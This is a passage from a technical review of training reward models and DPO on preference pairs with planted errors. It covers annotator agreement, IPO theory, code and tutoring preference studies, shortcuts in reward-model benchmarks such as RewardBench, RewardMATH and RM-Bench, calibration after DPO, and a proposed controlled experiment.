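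When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Those were judgments about values, and they expect preferences to be more stable when one answer is clearly better. A planted error makes one answer clearly worse, but only to a reader who notices it.

Measured agreement between annotators is modest. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which trained annotators and members of the public judged 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group saw a tie and the other did not.

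This disagreement explains the 60 to 70% ceiling that Lambert and colleagues report for older human preference test sets. Yet the best reward models they tested averaged about 75% across four such sets. One reason may be that a model can match individual labels more often than two people match each other. If the same share $p$ of people prefer the majority answer in every pair, two people agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Agreement of 63% then means that $p$ is about 0.755, so a model that always predicted the majority choice would be right about 75.5% of the time. But if people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the same 63% agreement would put the model's ceiling at 63%.

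For corrupted pairs, the ceiling depends only on the share of false labels.

### Certain labels and infinite rewards

Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the reward gap gives

$$\Delta = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is now the probability that people prefer the chosen answer. In DPO, the gap equals $\beta$ times the log of the factor by which training must raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The last column shows that factor for $\beta = 0.1$:

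| Preference for the chosen answer | Reward gap | Required change in the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | none |
| 65% | 0.62 | about 490 times |
| 99% | 4.6 | about 10²⁰ times |
| 100% | no finite value | no finite value |

If 65 of 100 people prefer one answer, the average loss is lowest when that answer scores 0.62 higher than the other. Widening the gap further adds more loss on the 35 opposing labels than it removes on the 65. If every label favours the same answer, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

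Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when a preference is certain, the best solution gives the rejected answer zero probability, however large the weight $\beta$ on the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Repeatedly lowering the probability of a wrong answer can also lower the probability of the correct one, for example when the two are nearly identical, even though zero may seem the right probability for a wrong answer. DPO also penalizes a harmless edit wrongly labelled as an error as strongly as it does a real error.

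Human data can lead to the same problem. Many datasets have only one label per pair, which makes every preference look certain. Even if 80% of people prefer an answer, three annotators will all choose it about half the time. Disagreement helps only if the training data includes conflicting labels on the same pair or on similar ones. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models scored the two answers in disputed pairs about as far apart as in pairs annotators agreed on, even when training included every annotator's label. So human data may not produce the small gaps that the formula implies.

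Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model offers some protection. It usually fits the preferences imperfectly, so its rewards stay finite, and the language model trained on them stays closer to the reference model. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it loses this protection. By this argument, corrupted pairs are riskier for DPO than for training a reward model.

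Their solution, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximises the probability of being preferred instead of its log odds. Raising that probability from 99% to 100% is then worth only 0.01, instead of an infinite amount. In the notation used for DPO, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\rho_\theta(y^{+})}{\rho_\theta(y^{-})} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

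With $\beta = 0.1$, the target for the log ratio is 5. The loss is therefore lowest when training has raised the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's by a factor of about 148, and it rises again beyond that. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and everyone prefers the first. DPO moves towards a probability of 100% for the first answer at any value of $\beta$. IPO stops at 99.3% when $\beta$ is 0.1 and at 62% when $\beta$ is 1.

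The paper's experiments used three or four possible answers and no language models. IPO also has known gaps:

- *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO limits the ratio between the answers but not how far each one moves from the reference model. Both can therefore still lose probability.
- *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the fixed target can be too small. With $\beta = 0.1$, a rejected answer that starts out more than 148 times as probable as the chosen one stays ahead even when the loss reaches zero. This is more likely with a model's own favourite mistakes than with random digit changes.

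IPO did no better than DPO on PORT's digit-corrupted pairs, but PORT's main DPO run made only one pass through the pairs, which limits overfitting. The theory gives a good reason to watch for overfitting when labels are certain, but this comparison doesn't show that overfitting lowered accuracy.

### When developers and tests judge the same code

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, compared human choices with checkable labels on the same programs. CodeFavor, their method for training judges of code, starts with the weaker program and looks for an improvement, which is the reverse of corruption.

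The first source of pairs was commits, which are saved changes to software. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model processed 22,469 commits to Python projects and filtered out those with no clear benefit. It rewrote the rest as 20,641 pairs, with the later version as the chosen answer, and added an instruction and a criterion such as readability.

The second source of pairs was repaired programs. An 8-billion-parameter model attempted 50,661 programming tasks, and the larger model reviewed each attempt. It judged that 82.1% needed improvement and revised them, giving 41,595 pairs. The weaker programs therefore contain natural faults, but the labels rely on the larger model's judgment because the method doesn't run tests.

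For evaluation, the researchers built CodePrefBench, a separate set of pairs with checkable labels. Tests decided which program was correct, a count of processor instructions decided which was faster, and a security scanner decided which was safer. Eighteen software developers took part, with three judging each pair and the majority deciding. A tie earned half a point. The last three columns, calculated from the scores and the reported uncertainty, separate the ties from the mistakes:

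| Quality | Pairs | Developers' score (%) | Right (%) | Tied (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | 84.9 | 75.5 | 18.8 | 5.7 |
| Efficiency | 352 | 74.9 | 69.6 | 10.6 | 19.8 |
| Security | 207 | 59.7 | 22.7 | 73.9 | 3.4 |

The developers scored low on security mostly because they saw no difference between the programs. When they did choose, they picked the safer program 87% of the time. On efficiency, they chose the slower program in a fifth of the pairs. Their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, since none reported low confidence on any of the three qualities. The judgments were also expensive, with each pair taking 23.4 minutes of developers' time at an estimated cost of $6.10.

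Some disagreements with the tests came from details the developers had overlooked. One task asked for a count of certain lower-case letters, and all three developers missed the words "lower-case". In another, they couldn't decide which of two programs was better because they hadn't considered an input of zero. On one security task, all three preferred a program that let an attacker insert system commands. Fatigue and careless reading don't affect a verifier, but it can catch a failure on an input of zero only if a test includes that input.

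The best language model in the 2024 study chose the correct program in 68.9% of pairs, 16 percentage points below the developers. Several models scored above 95% on security. These scores are old, so they are weak evidence of how well the judges available in 2026 perform.

The benchmark also tested general preference by having developers choose the program they would rather use. The researchers started with 309 tasks and kept only the 145 pairs on which the annotators' preferences did not conflict. More than half of the tasks produced no usable preference, even though the researchers had picked the two most different programs from eight attempts at each task.

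### Preferences between replies to a student

A tutor's reply can be correct but still poor. Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, trained reward models to rank replies to students who had made a mistake. In one conversation, a student gives 99 as the value of 6 times 9 + 2. One tutor explains that multiplication comes before addition. Another praises the attempt and asks what the student did first. Neither reply contains a mathematical error, but the annotators preferred the second because it left more of the reasoning to the student.

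Four annotators compared replies and agreed on this order of priorities: factual accuracy, identifying the mistake, guiding the student step by step, addressing the main misunderstanding, not giving away the final answer, and clarity. A pair made by planting a factual error would test only factual accuracy.

Petukhova and Kochmar trained on two kinds of pairs. The first came from an existing dataset in which people had rated each reply on eight qualities. The researchers combined these ratings using weights they chose themselves, such as 1.0 for locating the mistake and 0.05 for tone, and ranked the replies by the total. The labels therefore reflect both human ratings and the researchers' assumptions about which qualities matter most.

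For the second kind, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote replies to change particular qualities. It made good replies worse, for example by making them less clear or adding a factual error, and made weak replies better. Making good replies worse resembles corruption, extended to qualities that a program can't check. Two annotators reviewed samples of the resulting pairs and agreed with 97% and 92% of the labels.

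The table shows how often a reward model with half a billion parameters agreed with people on 414 test pairs:

| Training data | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|
| Ranked replies only | 68 |
| Rewritten replies only | 69 |
| Ranked replies and all rewritten replies | 69 |
| Ranked replies, plus good replies made less clear | 73 |
| Ranked replies, plus good replies made to reveal the answer | 67 |
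| Ranked replies, plus weak replies made better at locating the mistake | 74 |
| Ranked replies, plus weak replies made better at addressing the misunderstanding | 74 |

The two best mixtures both used improved weak replies instead of degraded good ones. But the lead over good replies rewritten to be less clear is only about four test pairs, far too few to show that improving replies works better than degrading them. The gain from 68% to 74% is statistically significant on its own, but the researchers tried more than a dozen mixtures and picked the best using the same test pairs. Two larger models gained at most one point from the winning mixtures. The results suggest that carefully chosen rewrites can help, but don't show that they do so reliably.

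### Choosing between two correct answers

Labels that come from a test suite or a planted error avoid several biases of human annotators. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, annotators tend to find longer answers more helpful and may prefer a fluent wrong answer. They may also reward an answer for agreeing with or flattering them.

A label based only on correctness can't rank two correct answers. In *RLPF* (2026), which used reinforcement learning for code, a model rewarded only for correctness passed the tests about as often as one rewarded for both correctness and speed, but many of its working programs were slow. With speed included in the reward, roughly 85% of the correct programs ran faster than the baseline. Speed can be measured, but *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) lists simplicity and brevity among the qualities for which no program can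 establish a best answer.

People care about more than correctness. *SWE-IF* (2025) tested 31 models and found that human preferences were best matched by a score combining correctness with how well a model followed instructions about the code. Instruction following distinguished the models more than correctness did. *BigCodeArena* (2025) collected about 4,700 human votes on code and found that reward models generally predicted the votes better when given the results of running the programs.

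A developer can use both kinds of data and keep the qualities separate by telling the model which ones to judge. In *Themis*, Paul and colleagues train reward models on more than 350,000 pairs of programs, covering correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security, and state in the prompt which qualities to score. They report that the other qualities need not interfere with judging correctness. In CodeFavor, Liu and colleagues also state the criterion. When they left it blank, one model's accuracy on security fell from 95.2% to 82.6%, while its accuracy on correctness barely changed.

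## Do corrupted pairs raise benchmark scores without improving judgement?

After training on corrupted pairs, a model may solve more problems without getting better at telling a right answer from a wrong one. The PORT and RISE results can't rule this out, because they show only how many problems the trained models solved. Benchmarks for reward models measure this judgement, but some contain clues that let a model score well without checking the work.

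### How to measure judgement

The most direct measure of a reward model's judgement is how often it scores a right answer above a wrong one to the same problem. The wrong answers should be natural errors. For the baker's subtraction, 60 − 24, the reward model should score 36 above the natural slip 46 as well as above the planted 32.

Picking the best of N answers (best-of-N selection) is harder. A good reward model should at least beat majority vote, which needs no reward model.

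Judgement also includes knowing when one is unsure. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts $n$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}_b$ their average confidence. Good ranking doesn't guarantee good calibration. A model that gives every right answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98 ranks them perfectly, but if half the answers are wrong, its ECE is about 0.5.

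### How a score can rise without better judgement

Training on a benchmark's own training set, as Lahlou and colleagues did with GSM8K, is normal practice, but part of the gain in score may come from the model adapting to the way those questions are written.

A developer can also test on errors planted in the same way as those in training. The bug detectors from 2022 scored almost perfectly on such a test but did much worse on real bugs. Even without planted errors, the score depends heavily on the choice of test pairs. Di and colleagues' reward model ranked 98.89% of pairs correctly in one test and 81.4% in another.

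Finally, test items can leak into training data. Several reward model benchmarks reuse problems from public tests such as HumanEval and MATH. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) avoided this by taking most of their prompts from unreleased conversations with chatbots and checking them for overlap with 20 common evaluations. They found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for existing reward models than for ones they had trained themselves, possibly because developers had tuned the existing models to the first version.

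In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues raise a similar suspicion about overfitting. When they changed the inputs to reward models in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing, accuracy dropped. They roughly halved the drop on one part of RewardBench by training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores.

### What RewardBench's reasoning items test

RewardBench has 1,431 reasoning items. Of these, 984 pair a correct program with a buggy one, and the other 447 pair a correct, human-written mathematics solution with a model's wrong answer. Lambert and colleagues weight the two groups equally in the reasoning score, although there are more than twice as many code items.

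The programs come from HumanEvalPack, which Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) made for *OctoPack* by adding a bug by hand to each of the 164 HumanEval solutions in six programming languages. Every buggy program runs but fails at least one test. In the first HumanEval problem, for example, the program must check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The bug removes the step that takes the absolute value of the difference between two numbers. If the numbers are 1 and 5 and the threshold is 2, the buggy program calculates 1 − 5 = −4, which is below 2, so it wrongly reports that the numbers are close.

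These benchmark pairs are corrupted pairs of the kind a developer might use for training. The two programs in each pair share nearly all their text, so style reveals little about which one is correct. But for a reward model trained on small planted bugs, the benchmark contains the same kind of error as the training data.

The 984 items are also less varied than their number suggests, because the researchers made each bug as similar as possible across the six languages. If a reward model got the same result on each bug in all six languages, its score would be only as reliable as one from 164 items. At 90% accuracy, the standard error would be 2.3 points instead of 1.0.

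The mathematics items have the opposite weakness. Their errors are natural, but a person wrote each right answer and GPT-4 wrote each wrong one. *AceMath* (2024), a report on a family of mathematics models, notes that human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed than those written by models. A reward model could therefore find the right answer by picking the shorter one.

### Nine wrong answers instead of one

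Kim, Kang and colleagues built RewardMATH to address this weakness (*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, 2024). Each problem has one right answer, which GPT-4 rewrote from the human solution, and nine wrong ones. According to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025), the wrong answers came from 14 models. A reward model passes only if it scores the right answer above all nine.

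Many reward models with about 95% accuracy or more on RewardBench's mathematics items scored around 30% or lower on RewardMATH. But random guessing also falls, from 50% to 10%, so the format accounts for some of the drop. To see how much, let $q$ be the probability that a reward model scores the right answer to a given problem above a randomly chosen wrong one. If the nine wrong answers are independent draws, then

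$$P(\text{beats all nine}) = \mathbb{E}[q^9] \;\ge\; (\mathbb{E}[q])^9$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over problems. A reward model with 95% accuracy against one wrong answer should therefore pass at least 63% of the time against nine that are equally easy to reject. The table compares this minimum with the actual results, using scores that AceMath reports:

| Reward model | RewardBench mathematics (%) | Minimum against nine equally easy answers (%) | RewardMATH (%) |
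|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7 | 88.9 | 20.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9 | 75.1 | 22.2 |
| InternLM2-7B-reward | 94.9 | 62.4 | 37.3 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 78.5 | 11.3 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0 | 69.1 | 68.5 |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1 | 76.7 | 68.9 |

ArmoRM, Skywork-Reward and InternLM2 scored far below the minimum, so the number of wrong answers alone can't explain their results. The individual comparisons must have been harder for them too. ArmoRM's score implies an accuracy of at most about 84% against a single wrong RewardMATH answer, compared with 98.7% on RewardBench. But for Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, the extra wrong answers could explain nearly the whole drop.

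Style is a likely reason for much of the rest, but this comparison doesn't isolate its effect. RewardMATH changed who wrote the right answers, and it also drew its wrong answers from different models, which may have made more convincing mistakes. Skywork-o1, a process reward model, provides some evidence that style matters, because it did worst on RewardBench but better than several of the others on RewardMATH. AceMath suggests that human-written solutions lack the reasoning steps such a model expects. The project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* also describes an experiment that combined right and wrong answers from the two benchmarks. Matching the style of the answers and using several wrong ones both made the benchmark more reliable.

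A high RewardBench score also doesn't guarantee good best-of-N selection. In a separate AceMath experiment, reward models chose among eight answers to each problem in seven mathematics and science tests. InternLM2-7B-reward chose a correct answer 62.5% of the time, less often than majority vote at 65.0%. AceMath-72B-RM reached 69.5%, out of a possible 77.2% if it had chosen a correct answer whenever there was one. AceMath's reward models were trained on solutions sampled from 14 models, so their results support training on varied natural errors, but AceMath doesn't compare these with planted errors.

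### Planted bugs and natural bugs

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, took their programming prompts from HumanEvalPack but used natural errors instead of its planted bugs. They sampled several programs for each prompt from GPT-4o, then kept one that passed the tests and one that failed. Because the same model wrote both programs, a reward model can't pick the correct one by recognising which model wrote it. They built the mathematics items the same way.

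The original answers were detailed and had headings and other formatting. The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite each one in two other styles, one concise and one detailed but in plain text. Comparing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per problem. In the three "hard" comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall average in 2024, 70.1%, but scored 46.6% on the hard comparisons. Its hard-comparison scores were 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, far enough below 50% to suggest that style often outweighed correctness. The 2026 RightDiff judge, a model of the same size, averaged 73.5% before reinforcement learning.

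RewardBench and RM-Bench allow a rough comparison of planted and natural bugs. The reward model FsfairX scored 86.4% on RewardBench's reasoning items, so it must have scored at least 72.8% on the planted bugs, even if it got every mathematics item right. On RM-Bench's natural bugs, it scored 54.8%. Another model, Eurus-RM-7B, scored 56.9% on the natural bugs and at least 72.6% on the planted ones. But the RM-Bench averages include pairs with mismatched styles. RM-Bench also kept only the 228 of 984 programming prompts for which GPT-4o wrote both a right and a wrong program, which probably removed the easiest tasks.

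*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that offers a comparison without the style changes. It includes 2,555 prompts from established benchmarks, each with 32 sampled answers that a verifier has checked. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* explains that altered copies of ideal answers don't represent the answers a reward model scores when it is used to guide training.

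ArmoRM's RewardBench scores imply an accuracy of about 96% on planted bugs, but its accuracy was 54% on PPE's sampled programs for MBPP+, a set of short Python problems. The two benchmarks use different problems, so the type of bug may not explain the whole gap. Still, a model that could recognise incorrect code in general would probably have scored higher on MBPP+.

Natural errors can contain shortcuts too. On the same programs, preferring the longer answer was right only 31% of the time, so preferring the shorter one would be right about 69% of the time, ignoring ties. Only one of the reward models that LMArena listed did better than that.

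### Which benchmarks predict training results?

A reward model benchmark is most useful if its scores predict the results of training a language model with the reward model. Kim and colleagues report a strong correlation between RewardMATH scores and the accuracy of language models after optimisation, but almost none for RewardBench.

Liu and colleagues compared four reward models' benchmark scores with the results of language models trained with those reward models through reinforcement learning. For results in mathematics, code and safety, the correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench. They call the RM-Bench correlation strong in their abstract, but its p-value is 0.07. The reported statistics are consistent with a sample of 12 data points, which is too small to show that RM-Bench is the better predictor.

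Malik and colleagues tested far more reward models on RewardBench 2. In most of its six domains, a reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Across 113 reward models, the average score correlated at 0.87 with accuracy at picking the best of 16 answers on other benchmarks. Some correlation is expected, because both tasks involve picking from several answers.

RewardBench 2 scores were much worse at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with 17 different reward models. The lowest-scoring ones gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 worked about equally well. Reward models built on a different base model from the language model's often did badly, even with top benchmark scores.

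On the 2025 RewardBench 2 leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge, led with 77.2% overall and 81.1% in mathematics. ArmoRM scored 66.1% in mathematics. These figures are useful for comparing benchmarks, but they predate the judges available in late 2026.

PPE used each of nine reward models to select training pairs from 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. It then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set with DPO and had people vote on the resulting models in blind comparisons. The best trained model was rated 1216, compared with 1178 for the original. Four of the nine were rated between 1172 and 1176, so their reward models gave no clear benefit.

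Accuracy on human preferences best predicted these ratings. Among the tests of correctness, mathematics was the best predictor. In the published scores, the correlation between accuracy and the ratings is about 0.75 for MATH and 0.41 for MBPP+. Nine models are too few for precise estimates, and the ratings measure what voters like, which may not be correctness.

### Does DPO make a model's confidence less reliable?

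Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same seven tasks. On the classification tasks, they calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities of the possible labels. On mathematics and trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". AUROC measures how well this confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

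| Training | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

DPO raised accuracy but made confidence slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Almost all of the decline came from GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The average for the other six tasks stayed at about 0.81.

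Calibration error fell after DPO, though, so confidence did not get worse in every way. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to higher accuracy, which brings an overconfident model's accuracy closer to its confidence. That can't be the whole explanation, because on TriviaQA without supporting documents, the calibration error fell from 0.255 to 0.172 even though accuracy dropped by about a point.

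The researchers argue that SFT teaches a model to match how often answers occur in the data, while DPO rewards it for widening the gap between two answers. This fits the earlier argument that labels with no uncertainty push DPO towards extreme probabilities. However, the rejected answers in the experiment were randomly chosen wrong labels for classification and self-checking, and empty strings for the mathematics and trivia questions. None were corrupted solutions, so even the mathematics pairs didn't show the model a wrong calculation. The experiment is a reason to measure confidence after DPO, but it doesn't show how planted errors would affect that confidence.

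### Training a model to reject false statements

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to judge corrupted mathematics directly. They took statements from research papers and generated a false version of each, changing as little else as possible, to make 3,026 matched pairs. They trained the model by GRPO, with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict of "true" or "false" and 0 otherwise. Since half of the statements were true, always answering "false" would earn only half the possible reward.

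A balanced test matters for the same reason. The official test sets of BrokenArXiv, the benchmark Cheng and colleagues used, contain only corrupted statements. On one version of the test, Euston scored 86.9%, compared with 40.4% before training, but a model could achieve such a gain just by answering "false" more often. The researchers therefore also tested it on 200 true and 200 false statements:

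| | Before training (%) | Euston (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, with missing verdicts counted as wrong | 29.5 | 63.75 |
| Correct verdicts among those given | 47.6 | 63.9 |
| False statements rejected | 38.0 | 79.0 |
| True statements rejected | 38.5 | 51.5 |

About half of the improvement in the first row came from the model learning to give a verdict at all. Before training, it ran out of space before giving one on 38% of the statements. The rest was better judgement, since Euston rejected false statements far more often than true ones.

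Euston still rejected more than half of the true statements. In work where 1% of statements are false, only about 1.5% of its rejections would be correct. It was more reliable when it gave different verdicts on the two members of a pair, which happened in 41% of pairs. It was right in 84.1% of those.

Euston may have become somewhat worse at solving problems as its judgement improved. Its accuracy on the 2026 AIME fell from 69.2% to 65.0%, though this drop could be due to chance. Among attempts that produced an answer, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 71.3%, partly because Euston finished more attempts at harder problems. An earlier version trained on less data also became better at judging statements, but its accuracy on the full test fell to 40.0%. Problem-solving and judgement can therefore change in opposite directions, so a developer needs to measure both.

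The false statements in the balanced test were also planted, so Euston's result doesn't show whether it would catch errors that mathematicians make by accident. Euston also judges individual claims instead of full solutions, and it didn't learn from preference pairs.

### What is known, and what is only suspected

The RewardMATH and AceMath results show that a reward model can get nearly every RewardBench mathematics item right and still be poor at choosing among answers. But these models were trained on many kinds of data, so we can't attribute their weaknesses to corrupted pairs.

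The idea that corrupted pairs raise problem-solving scores without improving judgement is only a suspicion, and there is some evidence against it. In experiments by Fanconi and colleagues, planted errors improved the reward model's choices without making the answering model more accurate. Chi and Wang's planted errors also helped a reward model find natural errors.

The self-correction study by Wu and colleagues comes closest to a direct test, because it trained models on about 100,000 planted incorrect steps and tested them on their own errors. The planted errors were realistic. For 70% of the Qwen2.5 solutions with natural errors, the program that planted errors had more than a 15% chance of producing exactly the same mistake. The models still noticed far fewer natural errors than planted ones. But the study used no preference pairs and had no comparison group trained on natural errors,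 so it can't settle the question.

### A direct test

A direct test would use the same problems and the same correct solutions in every training group. The problems should be new, to reduce the risk of leaks, and the base model should solve each one in some attempts and fail in others. Otherwise there would be no natural errors to compare with the planted ones. Researchers should check the steps of the correct solutions as well as the final answers. They would then form five groups:

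- SFT on the correct solutions alone.
- Pairs with one-digit edits, with the later steps recomputed.
- Pairs with a planted reasoning error, such as ignoring the rolls the baker has already sold.
- Pairs with the base model's own wrong solutions.
- The pairs with the model's own wrong solutions again, but with random labels.

Researchers would use each set of pairs to train an answering model with DPO and a separate reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. They should keep the number of pairs and training steps the same across sets, and choose settings on problems that aren't in the final test. They could add a further group to test whether it helps to include corrupted pairs from problems the model always or never solves.

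The main test set should contain natural errors from several models that were not used in training. For each problem, the right and wrong answers should come from the same model and be similar in length. A second test set with planted errors would show how much of any improvement depends on the way the errors were made.

The researchers would measure how many problems each answering model solves, how often each scorer ranks right answers above wrong ones, and whether each scorer beats majority vote when picking from 16 answers. They should also measure calibration and count false alarms on a set where most answers are right. The DPO-trained models can also act as scorers. In RM-Bench, such scorers beat ordinary reward models trained on the same preferences by 2.0 to 5.3 points.

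The test set has to be large enough to detect a modest difference. Suppose two scorers judge the same pairs, one pair per problem. The number of problems needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,d}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference in accuracy to detect and $d$ is the share of pairs that exactly one of the scorers ranks correctly. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If $d$ is 20%, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 1,740 problems. With only 164 problems, the number behind RewardBench's code items, the smallest detectable difference would be about 10 points. The researchers would also need to repeat each training run several times, because the formula doesn't cover random variation in training.

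The suspicion that corrupted pairs raise benchmark scores without improving judgement would be confirmed if training on one-digit edits helped the model solve more problems than SFT did, but the resulting scorers ranked natural errors no better than scorers trained on random labels. If they instead ranked them about as well as scorers trained on the model's own mistakes, planted errors would be a substitute for natural ones that is easier to produce.
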